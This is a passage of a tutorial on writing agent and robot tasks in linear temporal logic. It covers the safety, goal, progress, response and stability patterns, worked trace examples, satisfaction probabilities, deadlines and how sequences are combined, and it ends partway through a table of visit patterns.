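# Specifying Tasks for Agents in Linear Temporal Logic: Safety, Goal, Progress, Response and Stability

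## What a temporal formula says about an agent's behaviour

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Its formulas combine basic statements, such as "the robot is at the charger", with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Computer scientists first used it to prove programs correct, and it is now also used to give tasks to robots and learning agents. A task in LTL is a condition on the whole course of an agent's behaviour, such as that one event must never happen or that one event must follow another. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) identify five kinds of short formula (safety, goal, progress, response and stability) from which designers can build larger specifications.

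Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Proof methods at the time assumed that a program starts, computes an answer and stops. For an operating system, however, halting is "rather an abnormal situation", and correctness means that it goes on answering requests. Pnueli adapted a tense logic that Rescher and Urquhart had studied, keeping one operator for "always from now on" and one for "at some time from now on". Manna and Pnueli (1981) added "next" and "until" in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*. In 1977, Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* informally divided the properties of programs into safety (something will not happen) and liveness (something must happen); rigorous definitions came later. In a retrospective, Lamport traced the split to two things people already proved about ordinary programs, that they never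 stop with a wrong answer and that they do stop. Pnueli's notion of a system was broad enough to include robot-driving programs, but temporal logic was applied to agents only later. Littman and colleagues recount that Bacchus and colleagues used it in 1996 to define rewards that depend on a sequence of events, and that roboticists adopted it for motion and mission planning. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 19 environment variants for agents that learn to carry out LTL tasks.

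### The agent, its environment and its trace

Suppose a robot inspects a plant that has two checkpoints, a and b, a hazard zone, h, and a charger, c. The robot can be in at most one of these places at a time. It also has a battery warning, low.

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a distribution over starting states. Here a is an action, not the checkpoint. A state of the plant might record the robot's position and battery charge. The action "move north" usually moves the robot north, but on a wet floor it sometimes moves the robot sideways. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Standard definitions add a reward, a number the agent collects at each step, but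 the truth of a formula does not depend on it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a wider definition that lets the choice depend on the whole history of states and actions. Temporal tasks often require this history. For example, if a robot must visit two checkpoints and is in the corridor between them, it needs a record of where it has already been to choose which way to go.

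LTL refers to states only through atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each time step. The five used here are a, b, h, c and low. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. If the robot stands at the charger with the warning on, the label is {low, c}; in an empty corridor with a good battery, it is ∅. Five propositions allow 32 different sets, but only ten can occur because the robot is in at most one of the four places. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, calls labels the only channel through which a specification can refer to what happens in the MDP. A formula can limit speed, for example, only if some proposition mentions it.

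An agent following its policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Replacing each state with its label gives the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …, and the formula describes only this trace. Two runs with the same sequence of labels therefore count as the same behaviour, even if every motor command differs. Ordinary LTL describes infinite traces, which suits Pnueli's operating systems and a robot on permanent patrol. A variant, LTLf, is for runs that end.

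### Syntax and semantics

Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give the grammar in a compact form:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

Here ⊤ is the formula that is always true, p is any atomic proposition, and φ and ψ are formulas already built. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". X means "at the next step", and U means "until".

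For the semantics, let σ be a trace, σ₀ its first set, and σ[i…] the part of the trace that begins at position i. Write σ ⊨ φ for "σ satisfies φ". Every trace satisfies ⊤, and the other clauses are these:

- σ ⊨ p exactly when p is in σ₀.
- σ ⊨ ¬φ exactly when σ does not satisfy φ.
- σ ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when σ satisfies both φ and ψ.
- σ ⊨ X φ exactly when σ[1…] ⊨ φ.
- σ ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is some j ≥ 0 such that σ[j…] ⊨ ψ, and σ[i…] ⊨ φ for every i from 0 up to but not including j.

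A bare proposition concerns only the present moment. The formula a is true of a run that starts at checkpoint a, regardless of which checkpoints the run visits later.

The clause for U requires a moment j at which ψ holds, so a trace does not satisfy φ U ψ if φ holds forever but ψ never holds. The moment j may be 0, in which case φ need never hold. The clause imposes nothing after j, so φ may then either fail or continue to hold.

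The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" is φ ∨ ψ = ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and "if … then" is φ → ψ = ¬φ ∨ ψ, which is true whenever φ is false. "Eventually" is F φ = ⊤ U φ. Since ⊤ holds everywhere, the waiting condition in U is always met, so F φ requires only that φ hold at some position from 0 onwards. "Always" is G φ = ¬F ¬φ, which requires φ to hold at every position. Both include the present, as Pnueli's versions did, although the English word "eventually" suggests something later. "Weak until" is φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which drops the requirement that ψ eventually hold. Many authors write □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X.

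### Two traces of the inspection robot

An infinite trace that ends in a repeating loop has a finite description. *Generating Symbolic Reasoning Problems with Transformer GANs* (2021) uses the common name "lasso" for such a trace and writes it uvω, where u is a finite beginning and v is a finite block repeated for ever. Not every trace is a lasso, since a robot that tosses a coin at each junction may never settle into a cycle. But lassos are enough for finding examples, because if any trace satisfies an LTL formula, then some lasso does. *Linear Temporal Logic and Propositional Schemata, Back and Forth (extended version)* (2011) describes this result as a fundamental property of the logic.

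Two possible traces of the robot serve as examples. In the shortcut trace, the robot visits a, crosses the hazard zone h once, and then cycles between b and the charger forever. In the cautious trace, it cycles between b and the charger from the start and never visits a or h.

- Shortcut trace: ∅ {a} {h} (∅ {b} {low} {low, c})ω
- Cautious trace: ∅ ({b} ∅ {low} {low, c})ω

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
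|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut trace | ∅ | {a} | {h} | ∅ | {b} | {low} | {low, c} | ∅ |
| Cautious trace | ∅ | {b} | ∅ | {low} | {low, c} | {b} | ∅ | {low} |

**X a** is true if the first set left after dropping position 0 contains a. On the shortcut trace that set is {a}, so X a is true. On the cautious trace it is {b}, so X a is false.

**F a.** The shortcut trace satisfies F a because position 1 contains a, and one such position is enough. The cautious trace does not satisfy it. Positions 0 to 4 cover the beginning and one full turn of the loop, none of them contains a, and every later set repeats one of theirs. The result also depends on the starting point. From position 2 onwards, the shortcut trace no longer satisfies F a, because the robot never goes back.

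**G ¬h** is defined as ¬F ¬¬h, which simplifies to ¬F h. In the shortcut trace, h holds at position 2, so G ¬h is false whatever the agent does afterwards. In the cautious trace, h does not hold at any of positions 0 to 4, and therefore never holds in the whole trace, so G ¬h is true.

In **¬h U a**, the negation applies only to h, so the formula requires the robot to stay out of the hazard zone until it is at a. The formula is true on the shortcut trace with j = 1, because a holds at position 1 and h does not hold at position 0, the only earlier position. The visit to h at position 2 does not count because it comes after j. On the cautious trace, a never holds, so there is no candidate for j and the formula is false, even though the robot never enters the hazard zone. The weak until formula ¬h W a is true on the cautious trace because G ¬h is true there.

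If a designer writes ¬h U a to mean "keep out of the hazard zone", the formula accepts a robot that enters the zone only after a has held, and rejects a robot that stays out of the zone but never makes a true.

The same method works for formulas of any depth. On the shortcut trace, the part that begins at position 7 is identical to the part that begins at position 3, so every formula has the same truth value at both. The shortcut trace therefore has only seven distinct starting points to examine, and the cautious trace has five.

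Unlike the other operators, X is sensitive to the length of a time step. Suppose the robot's clock runs faster and the initial corridor takes up two positions, so that the shortcut trace begins ∅ ∅ {a}. Then F a, G ¬h and ¬h U a keep their truth values, but X a becomes false. Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, call a formula closed under stuttering if repeating positions in this way doesn't change its truth value, and every formula without X has this property. A task that uses X therefore needs a specified step length.

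### One trace, every trace, or a probability

So far each formula has been true or false of a single trace. A policy in an uncertain environment can produce many traces, so "the policy satisfies the formula" is ambiguous.

Program verification traditionally requires every run of a system to satisfy the formula φ. In RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Linear temporal logic*, a path satisfies a formula when its trace does, and a system satisfies it when every path from every initial state does. For agents in an MDP, the more common measure is the satisfaction probability. Guo and colleagues define it as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 if the run's trace satisfies φ and 0 otherwise, and they call a policy optimal if it maximises this probability. Littman and colleagues propose the same aim.

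Suppose the robot's policy takes it along a wet strip beside the hazard zone. With probability 0.9 it gets across and reaches a, and with probability 0.1 it slides into h first. The satisfaction probability of ¬h U a is therefore 0.9, and neither the formula nor its negation holds on every trace. This can happen even though each single trace satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, because a policy can produce traces of both kinds.

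Even satisfying a formula with probability 1 is weaker than satisfying it on every trace. For example, suppose a gate in front of a opens with probability ½ at each step, independently of earlier steps, and the robot's policy is to wait and then drive through. The chance that the robot is still waiting after n steps is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so F a has satisfaction probability 1. But the transition probabilities still allow the trace ∅ ∅ ∅ …, on which the gate never opens and F a is false. A verifier who requires F a to hold on every trace would therefore reject this policy, although most people would be happy with it.

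### How the labels carry part of the meaning

All of this assumes a labelling function, which somebody has to build in practice. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors that let the robot determine whether its run meets the specification. In the navigation tasks of Guo and colleagues, the software compares the agent's position with coloured regions and returns the propositions that hold. With camera images there may be no ready-made rule, and Giuri and colleagues note that the labelling function may then be unknown.

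The same formula specifies a different task when the labels change. Guo and colleagues offer a robot arm with two modes. One has propositions only for the regions that the grippers touch, so G ¬green can be true of a run in which the elbow sweeps through the green region. The other has separate propositions for the grippers and the arm. Giuri and colleagues test agents on a chessboard where the proposition queen is true on the queen's square and every square she attacks. F queen therefore doesn't mean "go to the queen", but a reader could not tell that from the formula alone.

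The proposition a means that the robot is at checkpoint a, not that it has just arrived there. If the robot starts at a and never moves, its trace is {a} {a} {a} …, which satisfies both F a and GF a, the formula that requires a to hold infinitely often. A designer who wants the robot to keep returning to a needs a proposition that means "arrives at a".

LTL can express arrival without a new label. Păun and Chechik write "A becomes true" as ¬A ∧ X A: false now, true at the next step. On the parked robot's trace ¬a ∧ X a is never true, which is the right answer. On the shortcut trace it is true at position 0, one step before the robot is in a, and this early detection is an easy source of errors. One of their examples is a robot that, after putting an object on a conveyor belt, should not hold another until a sensor at the end of the belt is true. The obvious formula is

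G((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → (¬hold U sensor))

When the left-hand side is true, however, the robot is still holding the object, so ¬hold is false and correct behaviour violates the formula unless sensor is already true. Păun and Chechik fix this by putting an X in front of the right-hand side, which becomes X(¬hold U sensor).

The alternative is to put the event into the model, for instance by having each state record the robot's previous position, so that L can assign the proposition "arrives at a" at the right moment. Păun and Chechik warn that such extra variables clutter the model, enlarge its state space and introduce mistakes. *About Time* (2025) attaches labels to pairs of a state and an action, so propositions can describe what the agent does as well as where it is. These labels still cannot express arrival on a wet floor, because "in the corridor, moving towards a" marks only an attempt,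 and whether the robot gets there depends on the next state.

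## Writing the five basic patterns

The five formulas that Littman and colleagues list are short, with at most two propositions and three operators. In the general versions below, g stands for a condition the designer wants, and b stands for a condition that is bad or that triggers a duty. This b is unrelated to checkpoint b. The third column replaces g and b with conditions for the inspection robot.

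| Pattern | General formula | Robot's version | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬b | G ¬h | ∅ ({a} ∅)ω | ∅ {h} ({a} ∅)ω |
| Goal | F g | F a | ∅ {a} (∅)ω | ∅ ({b} ∅)ω |
| Progress | GF g | GF a | ({a} ∅ {b} ∅)ω | ∅ {a} ∅ {a} (∅)ω |
| Response | G(b → F g) | G(low → F c) | ∅ ({low} {low, c} ∅)ω | ∅ {low} {low, c} (∅ {low})ω |
| Stability | FG g | FG c | ∅ {c} ∅ ({c})ω | (∅ {c})ω |

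### Safety

G ¬b means that b is false at every position, so a single step in the hazard zone violates G ¬h. The pattern suits prohibitions that always apply. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) takes two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks, a prohibition on crossing a solid double white line and a recommendation to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle. Each rule becomes a safety formula once a proposition is defined for its breach.

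An agent can often satisfy a safety formula by doing nothing. The robot avoids the hazard zone if it never leaves its first corridor, and a car stuck behind a badly parked vehicle obeys both Singapore rules if it waits there forever. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe the classic case from programming. A designer requires that two processes are never both in their critical sections (the parts of their code that must not run together), but forgets to require that each process gets its turn. A program that never lets either process enter its critical section then meets the specification.

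The usual mistake with this pattern is putting the negation on the wrong side of G. ¬G h means "not always in the hazard zone", which is true of a robot that starts outside the zone, drives in at the next step and stays there forever. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives an office robot five duties in one formula, the last of which is to avoid an epoxy floor. The printed formula ends in ¬G epoxy, but avoiding the floor requires G ¬epoxy. The example robot already satisfies ¬G epoxy at position 0, because it starts at its charger and not on the epoxy.

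### Goal

F g means that g holds at least once, now or later. It suits tasks that need to be done only once, such as inspecting a checkpoint or delivering a parcel. Manna and Pnueli note that such formulas cannot guarantee repetition, so programmers use them mainly for events that happen once in the life of a program, such as termination. In the table's violating trace, the robot visits checkpoint b forever and never reaches a.

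People mix up the goal pattern with stability, because "go to the charger" in English usually means "go there and stay". F c allows the robot to reach the charger and then leave. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) describes a task for simulated legged robots, part of which is to accelerate forward and then come to a full stop. The formula for this part has the form F(fast ∧ F slow), where, for the two-legged robot, "fast" means a forward velocity above 3 m/s and "slow" means one below 0 m/s. A robot can satisfy this by letting its velocity dip below zero for a moment after the sprint and then running on. Requiring a lasting stop takes a stability formula inside the goal formula, as in F(fast ∧ FG stopped), where "stopped" is true when the speed is close to zero.

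### Progress

GF g means that g holds infinitely often. F g is true at a position if g holds there or later, and G requires this at every position. So every occurrence of g is followed by another. Conversely, if g holds infinitely often, every position has a later g, so F g is true everywhere.

The pattern suits patrols, and Tumova and colleagues recommend it for periodic surveillance. The violating trace visits checkpoint a twice and never returns. Any other finite number of visits would also violate the pattern.

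GF g does not limit the gaps between visits to g, which may grow forever, or fix the share of time that the agent spends there. Bozkurt and colleagues also train a cart with a pole hinged to it, and they want the cart to stay near the centre of its track as much as possible. They write this as GF(the cart is within 10 m of the centre), but a cart that passes through that region once every million steps also satisfies the formula. The formula does not favour carts that stay inside the region, though the learning method in their experiments may well do so.

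Imperial College London's *A.4 Properties*, a help page for a model-checking tool, uses the word "progress" slightly differently. A designer lists several actions, and the property holds if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. For two checkpoints, a and b, this corresponds to GF(a ∨ b), which a robot can satisfy by returning to b forever and never visiting a. To specify a patrol of both checkpoints, the designer needs GF a ∧ GF b.

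### Response

G(b → F g) means that whenever b holds, g holds at the same position or later. Pnueli (1977) called this "eventuality" and "temporal implication", and noted that it includes as a special case the older notion of a correct program, one that eventually stops with the right answer if it starts on a proper input. The most common example, according to *Response Property Pattern* in the Specification Patterns online catalogue of formula templates, is that a system must grant a resource after a request for it.

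In the violating trace, the robot answers the warning at position 1 by charging at position 2, but ignores the warning at position 4 and every later one. The operator G makes the requirement apply at every position. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives x → F y, with no G in front, as its example of a response. That formula concerns only a trigger at position 0. The violating trace has no warning at position 0, so it satisfies low → F c whatever happens later.

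Response is easy to confuse with precedence, which requires that no effect occur before its cause. For the robot, precedence would be ¬c W low, "no charging before the first warning". Specification Patterns stresses that the two are not equivalent, because a response formula allows effects without causes. In the trace ({c} ∅)ω, the robot charges at every other step and never gets a warning, which satisfies G(low → F c) but violates ¬c W low. The table's violating trace satisfies precedence but not response, since its first warning comes before its first charge.

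One g can count as the response to many triggers. Suppose the warning light flickers and the robot's trace is ({low} ∅ {low} ∅ {low} {c})ω. Each charge then counts as the response to three warnings, and the formula is true. This is harmless for a battery, but wrong for a robot that must bring one parcel for each request. If the designer knows that at most three requests can be open at once, they can use three separate request propositions, each with its own delivery proposition. No LTL formula solves the problem in general, because it would have to match any number of open requests with the same number of deliveries.

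Manna and Pnueli compare five versions of "the system responds to p with q". The versions below use the robot's propositions. The one for the first warning uses only future operators, whereas Manna and Pnueli use a past operator.

| Formula | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|
| low → F c | If the warning is on at position 0, the robot charges at some time. |
| F low → F(low ∧ F c) | If there is ever a warning, the robot charges at or after the first one. |
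| G(low → F c) | The robot charges at or after every warning. |
| G(low → FG c) | After any warning, the robot sooner or later settles at the charger for good. |
| GF low → GF c | If there are infinitely many warnings, the robot charges infinitely often. |

The violating trace for the response pattern satisfies low → F c and F low → F(low ∧ F c), since the robot answers the first warning, but it violates the other three. GF low → GF c is also lenient. If the warnings eventually stop, it requires no charging, and if they continue forever, the robot may still ignore the first thousand. Manna and Pnueli add that nobody can build a system that waits to see whether there will be infinitely many requests, so a reasonable implementation has to try to answer all of them.

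### Stability

FG g means that from some position on, g holds forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the equivalent reading that g fails only finitely many times. The pattern suits tasks in which the agent must settle into a condition, such as parking or balancing, and it allows any finite delay before that happens.

During the delay, g may hold, fail and return. In the satisfying trace, the robot reaches the charger at position 1, leaves at position 2, and is back for good from position 3. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes stability differently, as the property that once a proposition p holds, nothing will violate it in the future. That description translates to G(p → G p), which neither implies FG p nor follows from it. With c for p,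 G(c → G c) is false on the satisfying trace, because the robot leaves the charger after its first visit. If the robot never reaches the charger, G(c → G c) is true and FG c is false.

The most common mistake is confusing FG with GF. The trace (∅ {c})ω violates FG c but satisfies GF c, because the robot returns to the charger at every second step but never stays there. In a patrol task, writing FG a instead of GF a for "keep visiting checkpoint a" requires the robot to eventually stay at a forever. Since the robot can be in only one place at a time, it will visit checkpoint b only finitely many times.

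### The patterns in standard learning tasks

Littman and colleagues match temporal formulas to five tasks that researchers have long used to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Task | What the agent must do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Reach the top of a hill (p) | F p |
| Cart pole | Move a cart so that the pole on it never falls (q) | G ¬q |
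| Taxi | Pick up a passenger (p), then deliver the passenger (q) | F(p ∧ F q) |
| Pendulum swing-up | Swing a pendulum upright (p) and hold it there | FG p |
| 4×3 grid | Reach one corner (p) without entering the bad square below it (q) | ¬q U p |

Mountain car is a plain instance of goal, cart pole of safety, and the pendulum of stability. The taxi formula puts one goal inside another, a simple case of ordered visits. The grid formula has the same form as ¬h U a, so it allows the agent to enter the bad square after reaching the goal, but this makes no difference because the task ends at the goal.

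The list has no example of progress or response. All five tasks either finish or settle into one condition, whereas progress and response describe a service that continues, as in the robot's patrol and battery examples.

Each formula matches a task, and the same machine can have several tasks. In Bozkurt and colleagues' version of cart pole, the pole may swing freely. Its tip must come within 25 cm of a height of −1 m and later within 25 cm of 1 m, which is the taxi formula again. The cart's speed must stay below 10 m/s throughout. This task combines a sequence of goals, a progress condition and a safety condition, and the pole pointing downwards is no longer a failure.

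### Which patterns imply which

For any condition g, four of the formulas form an order of strength:

G g ⇒ FG g ⇒ GF g ⇒ F g

From strongest to weakest, the formulas require g to hold at every position, at all but finitely many positions, at infinitely many positions, or at one or more positions. The safety pattern has the strongest form, with ¬b in place of g. The proof has one step for each implication.

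1. Suppose G g is true of a trace. Then g holds at every position from 0 on, so 0 is a position from which g holds for ever, and FG g is true.
2. Suppose FG g is true. Then there is a position n such that g holds at every position from n on. Take any position i, and let k be the larger of i and n. Since k is at least n, g holds at k, and since k is at least i, F g is true at i. As i could be any position, GF g is true.
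3. Suppose GF g is true. Then F g is true at every position, including position 0, so the trace satisfies F g.

No arrow can be reversed. With c for g, these traces break the three converses:

- ∅ ({c})ω satisfies FG c and violates G c, because the robot starts away from the charger.
- (∅ {c})ω satisfies GF c and violates FG c, because the robot always leaves again.
- {c} (∅)ω satisfies F c and violates GF c, because the robot never comes back.

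Any string of F's and G's in front of g reduces to one of the four prefixes F, G, FG and GF. FGF g is equivalent to GF g, because g holds infinitely often from some position on exactly when it holds infinitely often in the whole trace. GFG g is equivalent to FG g, because if g holds forever from some position on, then every position has such a point at or after it.

Under any given policy, the satisfaction probabilities follow the same order. Every trace that satisfies G g also satisfies FG g, so G g is at most as probable as FG g, and the same holds along the rest of the chain. These probabilities can differ by as much as 1. Suppose the robot starts at the charger, slips off it with probability 0.1 at each step, and always climbs back on at the next step. F c and GF c have satisfaction probability 1 because the robot always returns, while FG c and G c have probability 0 because it slips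 off infinitely often with probability 1. A designer who measured only GF c would not find out that the robot keeps slipping off.

Progress is the special case of response in which the trigger is always true. The response formula is then G(⊤ → F g), which simplifies to GF g because an implication with a true left-hand side has the same truth value as its right-hand side. GF g also implies G(b → F g) for every trigger b, because if a g is always still to come, then one is still to come whenever b holds.

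The converse fails when the trigger stops occurring. On the trace ∅ {low} {low, c} (∅)ω, the robot charges in response to the warning, and neither the warning nor the charging happens again, so G(low → F c) is true and GF c is false. If the trigger occurs infinitely often, the response must too, because GF b and G(b → F g) together imply GF g. A trace with no trigger also satisfies the response formula, which an agent may exploit by avoiding the trigger.

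### What the opposite of each pattern looks like

Because G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, a negation can move inwards past G or F if the two letters swap: ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ, and ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ. For the five patterns this gives:

- ¬G ¬b = F b
- ¬F g = G ¬g
- ¬GF g = F ¬F g = FG ¬g
- ¬FG g = G ¬G g = GF ¬g
- ¬G(b → F g) = F ¬(b → F g) = F(b ∧ ¬F g) = F(b ∧ G ¬g)

Negation turns safety into goal and progress into stability, and vice versa. Manna (2009) lists both pairs in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, and they also appear in *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a manual page for Spot, a software toolkit for temporal formulas. The negation of a response formula has a different form from the other patterns. It is true exactly when the trigger holds at some position and no answer occurs from that position on. A single unanswered trigger therefore violates the response formula, however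 many the agent has answered before.

The negation of GF g is FG ¬g. A common mistake is to use GF ¬g instead, but GF g and GF ¬g can both be true. On (∅ {c})ω, for example, the robot is at the charger infinitely often and away from it infinitely often. FG ¬c means that from some point on the robot is never at the charger, so it can hold on a trace with any finite number of charges, including none. A designer who wants to rule out the hazard zone should therefore not write ¬GF h, which is equivalent to FG ¬h and allows any finite number of visits.

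### Deadlines

None of the five patterns contains a deadline. In the usual version of mountain car, the agent loses a point at each step, so a faster climb scores higher. But F p is true whether the climb takes a hundred steps or a million. A response formula doesn't even require an upper bound on the delay. Suppose the robot answers its first warning after one step, its second after two, its third after three, and so on. It answers every warning, so G(low → F c) is true, but the delays have no upper bound.

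LTL can express a deadline by counting steps with X. "At the charger within three steps" becomes

c ∨ X(c ∨ X(c ∨ X c))

which is true if c holds now or at one of the next three positions. The response formula with this deadline is G(low → (c ∨ X(c ∨ X(c ∨ X c)))). Take the trace ∅ {low} {low} {low} {low} {low, c} (∅)ω. The warning comes on at position 1 and the robot reaches the charger at position 5, four steps later. The plain response formula is true, and the formula with the deadline is false because of the warning at position 1.

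The formula grows with the deadline. For a deadline of k steps, the nested version has k X's and k + 1 copies of c. If a designer writes out the cases separately, as c ∨ X c ∨ XX c ∨ XXX c, the number of X's is k(k + 1)/2. If the robot's clock ticks ten times a second and the robot has ten minutes to reach the charger, k is 6,000, so the nested formula has 6,000 X's and the written-out one has about 18 million. Even in the nested version, each extra digit in k makes the formula roughly ten times longer.

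The deadline also depends on how the designer builds the trace, because X refers to the next step, however long that step is. Tumova and colleagues describe several ways to build it. If the labels are read at fixed intervals, three nested X's measure a fixed time. In their main definition, however, the trace moves to a new position only when the labels change, so three nested X's cover three label changes, which may take a second or a day. Their office robot has the duty G(kitchen → X room), "visit the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen". If labels change only at boundaries, the meeting room must be the next region the robot enters after the kitchen. If labels are sampled ten times a second, the robot must be in the meeting room a tenth of a second after any sample in the kitchen, so it could never spend two consecutive samples in the kitchen unless it was in both rooms at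 once.

The usual remedies are two logics that have time limits in their operators. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval to each one, so F[0,3] c means "c holds at some time in the next three time units". A longer deadline changes only the number in the brackets. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Tumova and colleagues trace to work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004, has the same kind of intervals, but it describes signals that vary continuously. In place of atomic propositions it has thresholds on measured quantities. A designer could require that whenever the charge falls below 20 per cent, the robot come within half a metre of the charger in the next 600 seconds:

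G(charge < 20 → F[0,600] (distance ≤ 0.5))

STL can also measure by how much a run meets or misses a condition. For "distance ≤ 0.5", the score at each moment is 0.5 minus the distance. For F over an interval, the score is the highest score in the interval, and for G it is the lowest. If the robot's closest distance during the 600 seconds is 0.3 m, F[0,600] (distance ≤ 0.5) has a score of 0.2. If its closest distance is 0.9 m, the score is −0.4.

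The extra precision makes it harder to check and construct systems automatically. According to Tumova and colleagues, computers can in general determine whether a system satisfies an LTL formula, or construct a system that does, by searching finite graphs. For STL these problems are in general undecidable, which means no algorithm settles every case. Tumova and colleagues present MTL as a compromise because it has explicit time limits and still allows the use of graphs and games. For a deadline of a few steps on a regular clock, nested X's are enough, and the designer can keep the tools made for LTL.

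### Names in the literature

The formulas vary much less between sources than their names do. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, for instance, lists G ¬P under "absence" and F P under "existence". The table gives the name from Littman and colleagues' list first, then some alternatives.

| Formula | Littman and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬b | Safety | Invariance (Manna and Pnueli), absence (Specification Patterns) |
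| F g | Goal guarantee | Guarantee (Manna and Pnueli), reachability (Tumova and colleagues), existence (Specification Patterns) |
| GF g | Progress | Recurrence (Manna and Pnueli), repetition (Bozkurt and colleagues), response (Manna) |
| G(b → F g) | Response | Eventuality or temporal implication (Pnueli), follows or leads-to (Specification Patterns) |
| FG g | Stability | Persistence (Manna and Pnueli), stabilization (Voloshin and colleagues) |

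Some of these names refer to whole classes of properties, and the table shows the simplest formula in each class. Manna and Pnueli, who defined the classes, apologise in their 1990 paper for "the frequent changes in the names".

"Response" is the most confusing name, because it has meant both a formula and a class. In the 1990 paper, the class is called "recurrence", after the formula GF g, and G(p → F q) is a "response formula" in that class. It belongs there because it is equivalent to a formula beginning with GF, which holds when, infinitely often, no request is still waiting for an answer. Manna's 2009 lecture slides use "response" for both the class and G(p → F q), so a "response property" there may be a plain GF g with no trigger.

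The meaning of "progress" varies almost as much. Manna's slides contrast proof methods for safety properties with a later volume on "progress properties", a much wider use of the term than GF g. Voloshin and colleagues give x ∧ XF y as their example of progress, which means that x holds now and y holds at least once at some later step. They specify an endless loop between a yellow zone (y) and a red zone (r) by putting GF in front, as in GF(y ∧ XF r).

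## Combining patterns into a full task

Most tasks combine several patterns. For example, the inspection robot might be told to patrol a and then b forever, never enter h, and recharge when the battery is low. This instruction contains an ordered patrol, a prohibition and a response. To write such a task as one formula, a designer joins requirements with "and" or "or", nests temporal operators to put events in sequence, and sometimes limits a requirement to part of a run.

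### Conjunction and disjunction

Conjunction (∧) combines requirements that must all hold. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that translates instructions for robots into temporal logic. One version of the program picks patterns from a fixed list, fills in the places, and joins the results with ∧. "Visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2" becomes F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

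A verifier can check that every trace satisfies a conjunction by checking each conjunct separately, which often takes less computation than checking one long formula. But the probabilities of satisfying each conjunct don't generally determine the probability of satisfying them all. If a policy satisfies each of two formulas with probability 0.9, the probability that it satisfies both can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how often the failures occur in the same runs. With five conjuncts at 0.9 each, it could be as low as 0.5.

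G distributes over "and", so G(φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to G φ ∧ G ψ. F does not, because F a ∧ F b requires the robot to visit each checkpoint at some time, whereas F(a ∧ b) requires it to be at both at the same time, which is impossible.

With "or", the roles of F and G are reversed. F(a ∨ b) is equivalent to F a ∨ F b, but G(a ∨ b) is weaker than G a ∨ G b. This matters for an instruction such as "park at a or at b". FG a ∨ FG b requires the robot to settle at one of the two checkpoints. If the checkpoints are next to each other, a robot that shuttles between them forever also satisfies FG(a ∨ b).

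A disjunction lets the robot choose a different option in each run. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start and then visits either a or b, but not both. F a ∨ F b has satisfaction probability 1, although F a and F b have probability ½ each. The disjunction cannot express that the robot must make the same choice every time, so a designer who wants this has to compare the probabilities of F a and F b separately. The "or" is also inclusive, so a robot that visits both checkpoints satisfies F a ∨ F b.

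### Sequences

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, use a small example to show how easily a sequence goes wrong. The instruction is "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". Let k and o be the propositions for the two rooms. If the order doesn't matter, F k ∧ F o is enough. If the kitchen must come first, an expert might write

F(k ∧ F o)

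which requires a visit to the kitchen with a visit to the office at some point afterwards. But the trace {o} {k} {o} (∅)ω satisfies it too. The robot goes to the office first, then to the kitchen, then back to the office, and the formula places no condition on the first visit. Menghi and colleagues repair it by adding an until:

F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬o U k)

The second conjunct keeps the robot out of the office until it reaches the kitchen, and the trace above violates it at position 0.

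The until makes the nesting unnecessary, so the repaired formula is equivalent to F o ∧ (¬o U k). The until guarantees a position j where k holds, with o false at every earlier position. Since o holds somewhere, it must hold at j or later, so k ∧ F o is true at j.

The catalogue has four versions of "visit these places", which differ in how much order they impose.

| Name in the catalogue | Formula for kitchen and office | What it still allows |
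|---|---|---|
| Visit | F k ∧ F o | Either order |
| Sequenced visit | F(k ∧ F o) | An early visit to the office, if the robot goes there again after the kitchen |
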